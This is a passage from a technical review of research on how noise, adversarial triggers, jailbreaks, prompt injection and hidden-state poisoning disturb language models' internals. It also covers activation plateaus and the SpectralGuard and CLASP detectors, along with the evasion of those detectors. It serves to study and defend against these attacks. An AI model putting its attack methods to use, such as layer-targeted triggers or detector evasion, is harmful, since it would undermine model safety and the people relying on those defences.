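Chan and colleagues also compared the model's continuations of the clean and altered passages by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, as a share of their length. With random tokens this share was 0.18, 0.58 and 0.67 at the three strengths, and with random characters it was 0.54, 0.88 and 0.93. Both shares rise early and then flatten. Neither stays level and then jumps, although three strengths could easily miss such a jump. Random characters also alter a larger share of words than of characters. At a rate of 5%, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one wrong character.

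Chan and colleagues compared clean and altered runs inside GPT-2 using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA equals 1 if the vectors at different positions have the same pattern of similarities in both runs, and falls towards 0 as the patterns diverge. Similarity generally declined as the alterations became stronger. It was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens. However, a typo often splits a word into several tokens and shifts all the following words to new positions, so CKA ends up comparing vectors of different words. The researchers warn that this shift causes part of the apparent damage.

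They also estimated the number of directions in which the vectors spread out locally, using each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours. At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered this number in the early layers, while random tokens raised it the most. Altered text can therefore push the vectors towards rank collapse or away from it, depending on the type of alteration.

Among the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, the kind whose attention changed most differed from the kind that helped most when restored, much as the divergence and patching results differed. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. With 30% random tokens, the more a head behaved like this, the more its attention tended to spread out (a correlation of 0.57), but restoring the clean output of such heads did not help more than restoring others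 (−0.15). Restoring a head tended to help more the more it copied, meaning that it raised the probability of the tokens it attended to (0.74), even though the attention of copying heads had changed little more than that of other heads (0.13). These are only correlations, but the link between copying and recovery held after Chan and colleagues allowed for a head's layer and the size of its weights.

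The choice of replacement tokens also matters. HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to look for the replacements that raise the loss most, brought GPT-2's loss to 11.03 at 30% strength, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions. HotFlip raised the loss more than random replacement in all six models, and in GPT-2 it also changed the internal vectors more. It targets the final loss, unlike inputs that researchers optimise against one chosen layer.

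### Does adversarial text make processing erratic?

Text written to manipulate a model could, in principle, make its vectors jump about from layer to layer. Rahman (2025), in *The Laminar Flow Hypothesis*, proposes this for jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to answer requests that it would normally refuse. Rahman takes the vector h of the last token at each layer and defines the "velocity" between two layers as

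v_l = 1 − cos(h_l, h_{l+1}).

"Turbulence" is the variance of these velocities across the middle 80% of the layers. If a vector turned by the same large angle at every layer, its turbulence would be zero. Four velocities of 0.05 and one of 0.15 have a variance of 0.0016, so a single jump can produce a high value.

In Qwen2-1.5B, average turbulence rose from 0.0012 on harmless prompts to 0.0021 on jailbreaks, an increase of 75.4%. In Gemma-2B, it fell by 22.0%. Rahman suggests that Qwen's training creates a conflict between obeying and refusing, while Gemma detects an attack early and refuses automatically. The paper doesn't test this explanation or report whether the models refused.

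The experiment is also too small and uneven to be conclusive. It used ten prompts of each kind, and they were not matched pairs. A question about the capital of Bangladesh differs from a long role-playing jailbreak in length, subject and style, and any of these could affect the variance. Even the higher value corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.05, on a scale where velocity can reach 2. Turbulence also describes a single run, so unlike a Lyapunov exponent, it doesn't measure whether a tiny change in the input grows with depth.

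In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) used far more data, with over 62,000 inputs and six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In the altered inputs, an attacker had hidden an instruction in a document the model was supposed to process. The researchers treated the last-token vectors of many inputs at one layer as a cloud of points and described its shape with persistent homology. This method connects all points within a certain distance of each other, then increases the distance and records when separate groups merge and when loops appear and fill in. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of 1 join into a loop at a distance of 1, and the loop fills in at 1.41, when the diagonals connect.

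Attacks generally produced a cloud whose points merged at larger distances and formed fewer but longer-lasting loops. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", though the points were further apart than those of clean inputs. This wider spread alone could explain the later merging and the longer-lasting loops, because doubling the sides of a square of points doubles both the distance at which they merge and the lifetime of their loop. It would not reduce the number of loops, which was the least consistent of the three changes. That change reversed at the last layer of the smallest model and varied between layers in the largest.

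A change that recurs across models is hardly erratic. But the clouds describe how different inputs relate to one another, so they can't be used to tell whether the processing of one input is smooth. In a second analysis, more relevant to that question, Fay and colleagues paired each entry of a vector with the same entry one layer later and measured the loops in the resulting pattern. In Mistral 7B, the pattern for clean inputs started out more complex and became simpler with depth, while the pattern for attacks started out simpler and became more complex. The two clearly separated around layer 12. This is some evidence that attacks change how one layer's vectors turn into the next layer's, although an ordinary second task in the document might do the same.

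Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also report compression in *The Shape of Vulnerability*. They applied the method to attention between tokens in small models such as BERT and DistilGPT2, with 20 samples per condition. Attacks produced shorter-lived loops, and one type of attack raised the peak number of loops above normal. The two studies therefore use "compression" for different and partly opposite changes. Most of the models in Tsai's study can't follow instructions, and the paper's examples of manipulated answers are illustrations rather than recorded outputs.

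*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the best controls: each adversarial prompt is matched with a clean version of the same task. The researchers ran 500 reasoning pairs and 300 safety pairs through each of three Qwen2.5 models. They applied small classifiers to the models' activations to score seven "functional states", such as knowledge retrieval and commitment to an answer.

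Good answers turned bad in 1.8% to 6.2% of the reasoning pairs and 12.7% to 22.3% of the safety pairs. Much of this gap arises because the models solved few of the reasoning tasks even before the text was altered. Among pairs where the answer to the unaltered text was good, the rates were 10% to 26% for reasoning and 15% to 31% for safety. The reported shift in the dominant state was at most 0.133 for reasoning and 0.057 for safety. Many answers therefore flipped without a large overall change in these scores.

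The pairs that flipped may have changed more than those small shifts suggest. Ding and colleagues report that these pairs changed more than the others, by about three standard deviations on the strongest reasoning signals. But these signals are the most extreme of many, and the one for the 3B model is based on only nine flipped pairs. In the safety tests, which had more flips, the strongest differences were 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. Prompts designed to disrupt one particular state hit it 15% to 17% of the time, slightly above the 14% expected by chance. The classifiers may be too crude to locate the damage.

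### The collapse point

How much altered text a model can take before it fails is a question about output alone. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, answers it with a collapse point, the lowest level of severity k at which

accuracy(k) < 0.8 × accuracy(0),

where level 0 is the unaltered text. A model with 98% accuracy on the original problems collapses when it falls below 78%. This is a much milder condition than endless repetition, and a model beyond its collapse point may still solve most problems.

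The collapse point doesn't show whether the loss was sudden. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy, so its threshold is 72%. Its collapse point is 5 if its accuracy is 86%, 82%, 78%, 74% and 70% at levels 1 to 5, and also if it stays at 90% through level 4 and drops to 20% at level 5.

Golsefid expanded 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests, using seven families of alteration with five levels each, and gave them to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini. No model collapsed under paraphrasing or changes of format. Only Phi-4-mini collapsed under misspellings and other noise, at level 2. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 when the problem contained irrelevant sentences and at level 3 when it contained a lot of unnecessary background.

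Conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the task, made all four models collapse. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2, Phi-4-mini at level 4, and the other two only at level 5.

Golsefid also reports an average across levels that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. For irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.68, not far below its threshold of 0.71, which suggests that its score dropped early and then fell little further. Under conflicting instructions, Gemini stayed above its threshold of 0.75 through level 4 but averaged 0.74, so its score probably fell steeply at level 5.

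Averaged over all seven families, accuracy declined gently up to level 4 and then fell sharply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini and 41% to 46% for the others. The sharp drop occurred because the five levels of one family are different kinds of unanswerable question, not increasing amounts of the same disturbance. The correct response in this family is to say that the question has no answer. At level 5, where the questions have an impossible premise, the models other than Phi-4-mini scored only 7% to 8% because they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

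## Inputs built to disturb chosen layers

Typing errors and random words disturb every layer of a model. Researchers can also search for an input that changes the output of one chosen layer as much as possible. If damage to a single layer were enough to make a model collapse, such an input should cause collapse more reliably than typing errors or random words do.

### Triggers aimed at one hidden layer

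A universal trigger is a short phrase that changes a model's answers on many texts when placed before them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for phrases that raise the error of the model's final prediction. On pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, the triggers lowered accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%.

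Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, aimed at a hidden layer instead. They looked for one phrase t that would make the sum

Σ ‖l(t ⊕ x) − l(t₀ ⊕ x)‖_q^q

as large as possible. Here l is the output of the chosen layer, t ⊕ x is the text x with the phrase in front, t₀ is the phrase from the previous step of the search, and the sum runs over many texts. The formula raises the change in each entry of the output to the power q and adds up the results, so a high q favours phrases that change a few entries a lot. For example, changes of 3 and 1 give 10 when q is 2, less than the 12.5 for two changes of 2.5. When q is 10, they give about 59,000, compared with 19,000.

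This sum only determined which phrases the search considered. Of these, Tsymboi and colleagues kept the phrase that changed the most labels, even if another moved the layer further. They don't report how far the final phrases moved the layer.

The experiments tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three transformers with 12 layers each. These models classify texts instead of writing them, and each token can attend to the tokens on both sides. The main comparisons used three datasets from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The models had to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). The measure was the fooling rate, the share of texts whose label changes when the phrase is added.

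Targeting a hidden layer worked about as well as targeting the output. Across these three datasets and two others, phrases of up to six tokens had an average fooling rate of 43.2% with the layerwise method and 43.1% with the older method. The layerwise result came from a search over 72 combinations of layer and q for each phrase length.

Higher layers were generally better targets. Tsymboi and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which mainly changes a model's higher layers and may make them depend on certain words. That can't be the whole explanation, because ALBERT's higher layers were also better targets, even though all 12 of its layers use the same weights. It may also matter that a change near the output passes through fewer layers that could offset it.

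The layerwise method had a clearer advantage when phrases found on one model were tried on another. Over 18 such transfers, its average fooling rate was 39.8%, compared with 30.5% for the older method, a gain of 9.3 percentage points. The gain was 18.3 points on MRPC, 7.2 on QNLI and 2.5 on SST-2, but the older method did better in four of the 18 transfers. The comparison also favoured the layerwise method because Tsymboi and colleagues tried the best phrase from each layer on the target model and kept the winner, while the older method got a single attempt. The winning phrases came from layers ranging from 1 to 11, with nine of the 18 from layers 1 to 5, so these models did not share a weak point at any particular depth.

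### Why a wrong label is not a collapsed layer

A fooling rate measures only how often the label changes, and the label can change even when a layer preserves all the differences between token vectors. Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 2) and (4, −1), and the classifier answers "positive" if the first entry of the first vector is above zero. A trigger that adds (−3, 0) to both vectors turns them into (−2, 2) and (1, −1). This changes the label, but the difference between the vectors is still (3, −3). If the trigger instead turned both vectors into (1, 2), the layer would have collapsed completely, but the fooling rate would be zero because the label would stay the same.

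The results suggest that the added phrase may make the model give every text the same label. With phrases of up to six tokens, the layerwise method's fooling rates levelled off at 48% to 53% on SST-2 and QNLI and at 68% to 71% on MRPC. These are roughly the rates we would expect from such a failure, since about half the examples in SST-2 and QNLI have each label and about two thirds of the pairs in MRPC have the same meaning. The model would then be useless as a classifier while the phrase was present, but its layers might still represent the texts quite differently from one another.

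The words in the triggers point to a simple reason for the changed labels. Tsymboi and colleagues calculated how strongly each word is associated with a label, using the logarithm of

p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)).

If half of all reviews are negative but 90% of reviews with a certain word are negative, the ratio is 1.8 and its logarithm is 0.59. Many words in the triggers ranked near the top of the vocabulary on this measure. The triggers for negative reviews included "worst" and "fails", for example. A model that has learned to treat such words as evidence can change its answer without any breakdown in its layers. Some of the new labels may even be right, because a phrase can change the meaning of the text that follows, as Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge.

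More recent work still measures triggers by their effect on labels. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the triggers sound more natural and lowered accuracy to 4% on positive texts and 12% on negative ones. A model that labelled every text negative would score 0% on the positive texts, so we can't infer what happened inside the model from low accuracy alone.

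### The memory of a state space model

A better test would measure the inside of the model directly, as a 2026 experiment on the language model Mamba does. Mamba is a state space model, which has no attention. A transformer keeps keys and values for all earlier tokens, whereas each layer of a state space model compresses the earlier text into a recurrent state, a fixed set of numbers that it updates at every token. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, give the update as

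hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

where xₜ is the layer's input at token t and hₜ is its state. The matrix Aₜ determines how much of the old state remains. Since the layer computes Aₜ from the current token, some tokens make it keep its memory and others make it discard most of it.

Hossain, Logan and colleagues, in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, point out that a fixed-size state has to lose some information on long texts, even without an attack. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, describe two other weaknesses that also arise without an attack: state space models, including Mamba, rely too heavily on recent text, and their hidden states become hard to tell apart in deeper layers, much as in rank collapse.

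The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In Mamba, Aₜ is diagonal, so each number in the state shrinks by its own factor at every token, and the spectral radius is the largest of these factors. For example, if a state has two numbers with factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.9. After three tokens, 73% of the first number and 12.5% of the second remain.

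The half-life of the longest-lasting number is how many tokens it takes to halve. If the spectral radius ρ is the same at every token, the half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(ρ).

| Spectral radius | Half-life in tokens | Left after ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34.3 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 35% |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.0006% |

This calculation doesn't work for every state space model. In *The Illusion of State*, Dadwal proves that memory after k tokens can follow k^(m−1)ρ^k, where ρ is the spectral radius and m depends on the structure of the matrix. For a diagonal matrix, m is 1, which leaves only ρ^k. A model with a higher m can remember for much longer than you would expect from ρ alone.

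### The reported collapse of Mamba-130M

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tested inputs designed to lower the spectral radius of Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model with 130 million parameters. The stated objective sums the radius over the tokens and does not specify a layer, so the damaged layers were not chosen in advance.

The spectral radius was about 0.95 on normal text. The designed inputs left it near that value in layers 0 to 3 but lowered it to below 0.30 in layers 4 to 10, which cut the half-life in those layers from about 13.5 tokens to less than 0.6. Bonetto also reports large losses on four tasks.

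| Task | Normal input | Designed input |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling which value belongs to a key | 72.3% | 19.8% |
| Questions about long documents | 68.4% | 23.1% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 61.3% | 18.7% |
| Writing short programs | 48.0% | 12.0% |

Taken at face value, this is a collapse of memory in a group of neighbouring layers, with a severe loss of performance. It isn't rank collapse, because a layer can lose information about earlier text and still give the current tokens distinct vectors. It also differs from endless repetition, because Bonetto designed the inputs to leave the output looking plausible.

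The paper is unclear about how severe the memory loss was. In the text, Bonetto describes each layer's value as the lowest radius in the whole sequence, but the caption of the corresponding graph describes it as the average. Over ten tokens, a radius of 0.30 at every token would erase almost all of the longest-lasting number, while about 19% would survive if only one token had that radius and the other nine had 0.95. An appendix also places the damage differently, with a radius of about 0.32 in layers 1 to 8 and 0.65 in later layers.

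Bonetto's claim that memory shrank from 1.17 million tokens to 45 doesn't fit the paper's own formula, in which the length of memory is a constant divided by ln(1/ρ). Lowering ρ from 0.98 to 0.32, the average values in that experiment, would shorten memory by a factor of about 56, not 26,000. With the error tolerance that Bonetto uses in another example, memory would fall from about 570 tokens to 10, which would still be a serious loss.

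### A sudden or a gradual loss

Bonetto also describes a sharp transition at a radius of about 0.90. Recall was above 80% at radii of at least 0.95, between 50% and 80% at radii from 0.85 to 0.95, and below 30% at radii under 0.85.

The loss looks less sudden when measured against memory length. As the radius falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the half-life drops from 13.5 tokens to 4.3. Because a small change in the radius can shorten memory this much, recall that declines steadily as memory shortens could seem to drop suddenly when measured against the radius.

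Bonetto then lowered the radius directly, without changing the text. On a test that the untouched model solved perfectly, capping the radius at 0.99 in a single layer reduced accuracy to 2%. This would be the paper's strongest evidence that disturbing one layer can make a model fail, but it is hard to believe. A cap of 0.99 has no effect on a layer whose radius is 0.95 or 0.98, the normal values in the other experiments. Even where the cap does take effect, the half-life is 69 tokens. The code for the cap may have damaged the layer in some other way. Bonetto doesn't report running the same code with the cap set at 1, which should change nothing and would help to rule this out.

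The scores on normal input are also doubtful. Mamba-130M reportedly solved 61.3% of the GSM8K problems. Conzelmann and colleagues measured 83% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Le Mercier and colleagues found that the much larger Mamba-2.8B answered only 61.5% of true-or-false questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores on normal input are wrong, the size of the losses is uncertain too.

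### What the detector detects

SpectralGuard, the detector Bonetto's paper is named after, monitors the spectral radius in all 24 layers. In a test on 250 attack prompts and 250 normal ones, it caught 245 attacks and raised 15 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.961. The score fell to 0.842 against attackers who imitated normal values across several layers.

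A false-alarm rate of 6% would be a problem in practice. If 10 out of 10,000 prompts were attacks, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 600 harmless prompts.

It's also unclear whether the detector responds to memory loss. Bonetto describes the attack prompts in this protocol as word shuffles, while the normal prompts came from Wikipedia. A detector could separate the two groups by their word order, even if the model's memory were intact. In one test on such prompts, which measured only one layer, the average radius was 0.9090 for attacks and 0.9086 for normal text. In a separate experiment with GPT-2, a classifier using only the prompts' wording separated the two groups perfectly. Bonetto therefore draws no conclusion about transformers from that experiment, but the same problem could affect the tests on Mamba.

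Some of the reported figures can't be right. In one table, false alarms fall from 3% to zero as the alarm threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.25. But the detector sounds an alarm whenever the radius is below the threshold, so raising the threshold can't reduce false alarms. In another table, a perplexity filter catches 31% of attacks and flags 2% of normal prompts. With equal numbers of attacks and normal prompts, about 94% of its alarms should be correct, but the table lists 42%. These errors make the comparison between SpectralGuard and simpler filters unreliable.

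A low radius doesn't always mean failure, either. Zamba2, a larger model that combines Mamba-style layers with attention, had an average radius of 0.294 on normal text, below the 0.30 that Bonetto treats as critical in Mamba-130M. Bonetto suggests that attention handles part of Zamba2's long-range memory. If so, whether a given radius is harmful depends on the model's design.

The Ghent University group that studied hidden state poisoning used better controls to test its own detector. In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) inserted attack phrases into 2,483 CVs and put harmless phrases of similar form in the same places in a second copy of the CVs. The detector, which reads the outputs of a Mamba model's layers, reached an F1 of 99.3% for whole documents and 91.6% when the attack phrases differed in structure from those in training. The matched phrases make it less likely that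 the detector reacts only to the position or form of an insertion. But the test still measures whether the detector recognises certain kinds of phrase, not how much a model has forgotten.

### Tests on larger models

Bonetto is a single independent researcher, and a search found no replication of the Mamba-130M results. The paper suggests that the effect weakens in larger models. Inputs designed for a 370-million-parameter Mamba lowered accuracy by 38.2 points in a 1.4-billion-parameter model and by 28.7 points in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 52.5 points in the main experiment on Mamba-130M. However, inputs designed specifically for the larger models might lower their accuracy more.

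Le Mercier and colleagues provide the most useful separate evidence, though they didn't try to reproduce Bonetto's measurements. They gave Mamba-2.8B the abstract of a research paper, then a short attack phrase, then six other abstracts, and asked it true-or-false questions about the first abstract. In the simplest version, seven phrases lowered its average accuracy from 62.1% to 54.5%. They report this as a 62% drop because they measure only the margin above guessing. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, even when its answers were close to guesses.

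They also designed inputs to overwrite the state of the first layer. After such an input, the state pointed in almost the same direction as if the model had never read the abstract, with a cosine similarity above 0.998. Yet most of these inputs harmed accuracy less than the ordinary attack phrases did. Nearly erasing one layer's state was therefore not enough to make the model fail, which makes sense because each of the other 63 layers has its own state. The erasure may also have been incomplete. A cosine similarity of 0.998 still leaves an angle of about 4 degrees, and that difference could contain information about the abstract.

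Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that overwriting the first layer is "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful attack. Their results support only the claim that it is not sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they would need evidence that attacks fail whenever the first layer's state is not overwritten.

Layer 29, further up, seemed to matter more. Across the attack phrases, accuracy was lower when this layer produced a larger output right after the phrase, with a correlation of −0.97. An input designed to enlarge that output lowered accuracy to about 56%. These results don't prove that layer 29 caused the failures, because changing the text also affects other layers. Le Mercier and colleagues note that a proper test would keep the text fixed and change only the size of layer 29's output.

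Models with attention were much harder to disturb. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer, answered at least 99% of the questions correctly with every phrase, and so did Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers with attention. Another input, which contained a special marker token, reduced Jamba's score to zero, but SmolLM3-3B and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters resisted it.

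That zero doesn't show how the model failed, because any accuracy of 50% or less scores zero. The model could have been guessing at random, giving the same answer every time or producing unusable output. The researchers suspect that the marker token disrupted attention as well as the recurrent state, so the result can't be attributed to the Mamba layers alone, or to any single one of them. The same input also reduced the score of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, to zero, but Pythia's accuracy was already close to chance.

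A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that aimed inputs at a chosen layer of a larger transformer and measured collapse directly. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) continued the work on hidden layers, but with image models. The closest result for a language model comes from a 2025 study of a model with 1 billion parameters, which found that later layers undid a change that an input had forced on one early layer.

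## Small pushes on activations and how later layers correct them

Researchers can move one token's residual stream by a known amount at a single layer, which disturbs that layer more precisely than any input can. In most of these experiments, small pushes have very little effect, but the output changes quickly once the push exceeds a certain size.

### Rotating an activation

The usual method takes a token's stream vector a after an early layer and turns it towards another direction d while keeping its length constant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, write the rotated vector as

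a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

where α is the angle, ‖a‖ is the length of a, and d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a.

For example, let a be (10, 0) and d be (3, 4). The part of d at right angles to a is (0, 4). Rotating a by 20 degrees in that direction gives (9.4, 3.4), which still has a length of 10. The old and new vectors are 3.5 apart, so the push equals 35% of the vector's length. A rotation by α moves the vector by 2 sin(α/2) times its length, which is 68% at 40 degrees and 141% at 90 degrees.

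The researcher puts the rotated vector back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and compares the result with a normal run, using either the KL divergence between the two predictions or the distance between the two residual streams at a late layer. Repeating this for many angles gives a damage curve. An activation plateau is a region around a normal activation where the curve stays almost flat.

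### Flat regions with sharp edges

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token web texts and rotated the last token's vector after the first layer in random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

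The artificial vectors are an important control because a KL curve starts out flat in any smooth model. For small angles, the divergence grows with the square of the angle, so a tenth of the angle causes a hundredth of the divergence. This also applies to artificial starting points, so it can't explain why only the real ones had a long plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel caution that there may be another trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

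In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value for one real text, A, to its value for another, B. The points on this line are A + α(B − A), where α now runs from 0 to 1. In one pair, the first text was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B most often continues with "quiet". The second had "in" in place of "very", and the model most often continues it with "a". As α increased, the output stayed close to that of the first text, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to that of the second. Janiak and colleagues call the parts where the output barely changes stable regions.

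For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that texts with similar meanings share a region. The curves alone don't prove this, because they divided each curve by its own final value, so a steady rise to 100% looks the same whether the total change is tiny or large. The contrast between similar and dissimilar texts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

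Janiak and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained OLMo models, the output changed almost linearly as the activations moved from one text's values to the other's. The change became more abrupt as training progressed, and it was more abrupt in larger models. Stable regions therefore develop through training rather than as a by-product of the architecture.

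The plateaus are also much larger than the regions in which individual neurons keep the same sign. Between two texts separated by a single jump, hundreds or thousands of gates (numbers that scale the neurons in Qwen2's feed-forward step) changed sign in the last layer alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may not apply to every version of Gemma.

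### The doubt about sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also turned real activations in GPT-2 towards either another real activation or a random vector. The output seemed to change at a smaller angle when the target was a real activation. They expected such sensitive directions if models represent concepts, or features, as directions. Two real activations would then differ in a limited number of features, and a push from one towards the other would concentrate on those features.

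Heimersheim later added a note to the post saying that, as of September 2024, he was less confident in this result. In follow-up work with Lee, he had found that the choice of random directions for comparison itself affects the result, which might explain most of the difference. The original experiment had already matched the random vectors to the overall spread of real activations, so even a fairly careful baseline can mislead. This doubt doesn't apply to the plateaus, because the plateau experiment applied the same random pushes to different starting points.

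### Where plateaus form

A 2025 experiment tracked plateaus through the layers of GPT-2 Large, using pairs of texts that differed only in the last token. Each layer made the flat parts slightly flatter and the jump slightly steeper. Plateaus were weaker when the researchers intervened later in the model, where fewer layers remained. Some pairs of texts showed no plateau at all.

A simple calculation shows how weak effects across many layers can add up to a sharp edge. Let t be the position between the two texts, from 0 to 1, and suppose that every layer changes t to 3t² − 2t³, a formula invented for illustration. This pulls points towards the nearer end and pushes points near the middle apart.

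| Starting position | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.998 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

A push from 0 to 0.30 disappears after a few layers, but the nearby positions 0.48 and 0.52 end up at opposite ends. The same rule makes later layers correct small pushes and causes the abrupt change between 0.48 and 0.52.

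In GPT-2 Large, the feed-forward steps seem to cause the plateaus. The researchers froze the output of either the attention or the feed-forward steps at its average over all positions between the two texts. Freezing attention hardly changed the curves, while freezing the feed-forward steps eliminated the plateaus. The feed-forward steps were also most sensitive to small changes at the boundary. Layer normalisation doesn't seem necessary, because the plateaus were almost the same in a version of the model without it, although that version had started out with it.

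The freezing test shows where plateaus come from but not why they exist. A frozen step adds the same vector at every position, so freezing removes the step's entire response to a push, whether that response corrects an error or serves some other purpose.

### Neighbouring layers that counteract each other

Patrawala and colleagues found that the additions of neighbouring layers tend to point in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, they multiplied the earlier layer's addition by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it to the next layer. The next layer's opposition increased nearly linearly with the factor. At a factor of 0, the next layer's addition could point in the same direction as the missing one, partly replacing it. Above 2, the opposition began to weaken.

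For each pair of layers, Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the second layer responds to a tiny push along each of the 50 strongest directions in the first layer's addition. A value of −1 means that the second layer cancels the push completely, 0 means that it leaves the push alone, and 0.5 means that it increases the push by half. Where the layers counteracted each other in Llama 3.1 8B, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the second layer roughly cancelled pushes in some directions and increased pushes in others by about half. In pairs that did not counteract each other, most values were near 0.

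This happens on ordinary text, with no error introduced. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this idea directly, though some of their results fit it. Neighbouring layers counteracted each other 12.4 times on average at a line break, whose role depends on context, and 7.6 times at the word "sustainability". In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

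These corrections may make a push smaller, but there are two reasons to doubt that they cause the plateaus. First, a proportional correction doesn't produce a flat region with a sharp edge. If the next layer cancelled half of every push, pushes of 1 and 10 would shrink to 0.5 and 5, and the damage curve would still be a straight line. Second, GPT-2 and Phi models also show plateaus, even though Patrawala and colleagues did not find the counteracting pattern in either family.

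### A test of feature-specific error correction

The term "error correction" comes from a theory about superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995). If the first is active with strength 10 and the second is absent, the dot product with the second direction is still 1. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model computing with such features must suppress this interference while preserving the real signal.

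If so, a push along one feature should have more effect than an equally large push split between two features, because each half looks more like interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating the last token's vector at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measuring the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum change along the less responsive direction.

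They then fitted the exponent p in

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, α is the angle for a mixture of them, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture (45 degrees means equal parts). If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is above 2, mixtures need a larger push than pure directions to break the plateau.

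The candidate features came from three methods. The first finds contrastive directions, which are average differences in activations between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into a few active parts. The third, MELBO, searches for directions that change later layers as much as possible. The last column of the table gives the angle, calculated from the formula, at which an equal mixture would break the plateau if each pure direction broke it at 20 degrees.

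| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval | Angle for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 21.3° |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 20.9° |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 20.7° |
| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 20.2° |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 20.1° |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 20.1° |

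The result for contrastive directions held in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of change. The exponent also fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones. Differences between random pairs of texts are a strict control because they have the same kind of statistical structure as contrastive directions but no shared meaning. This control makes it less likely that a poor baseline explains the result, as one may have in 2024.

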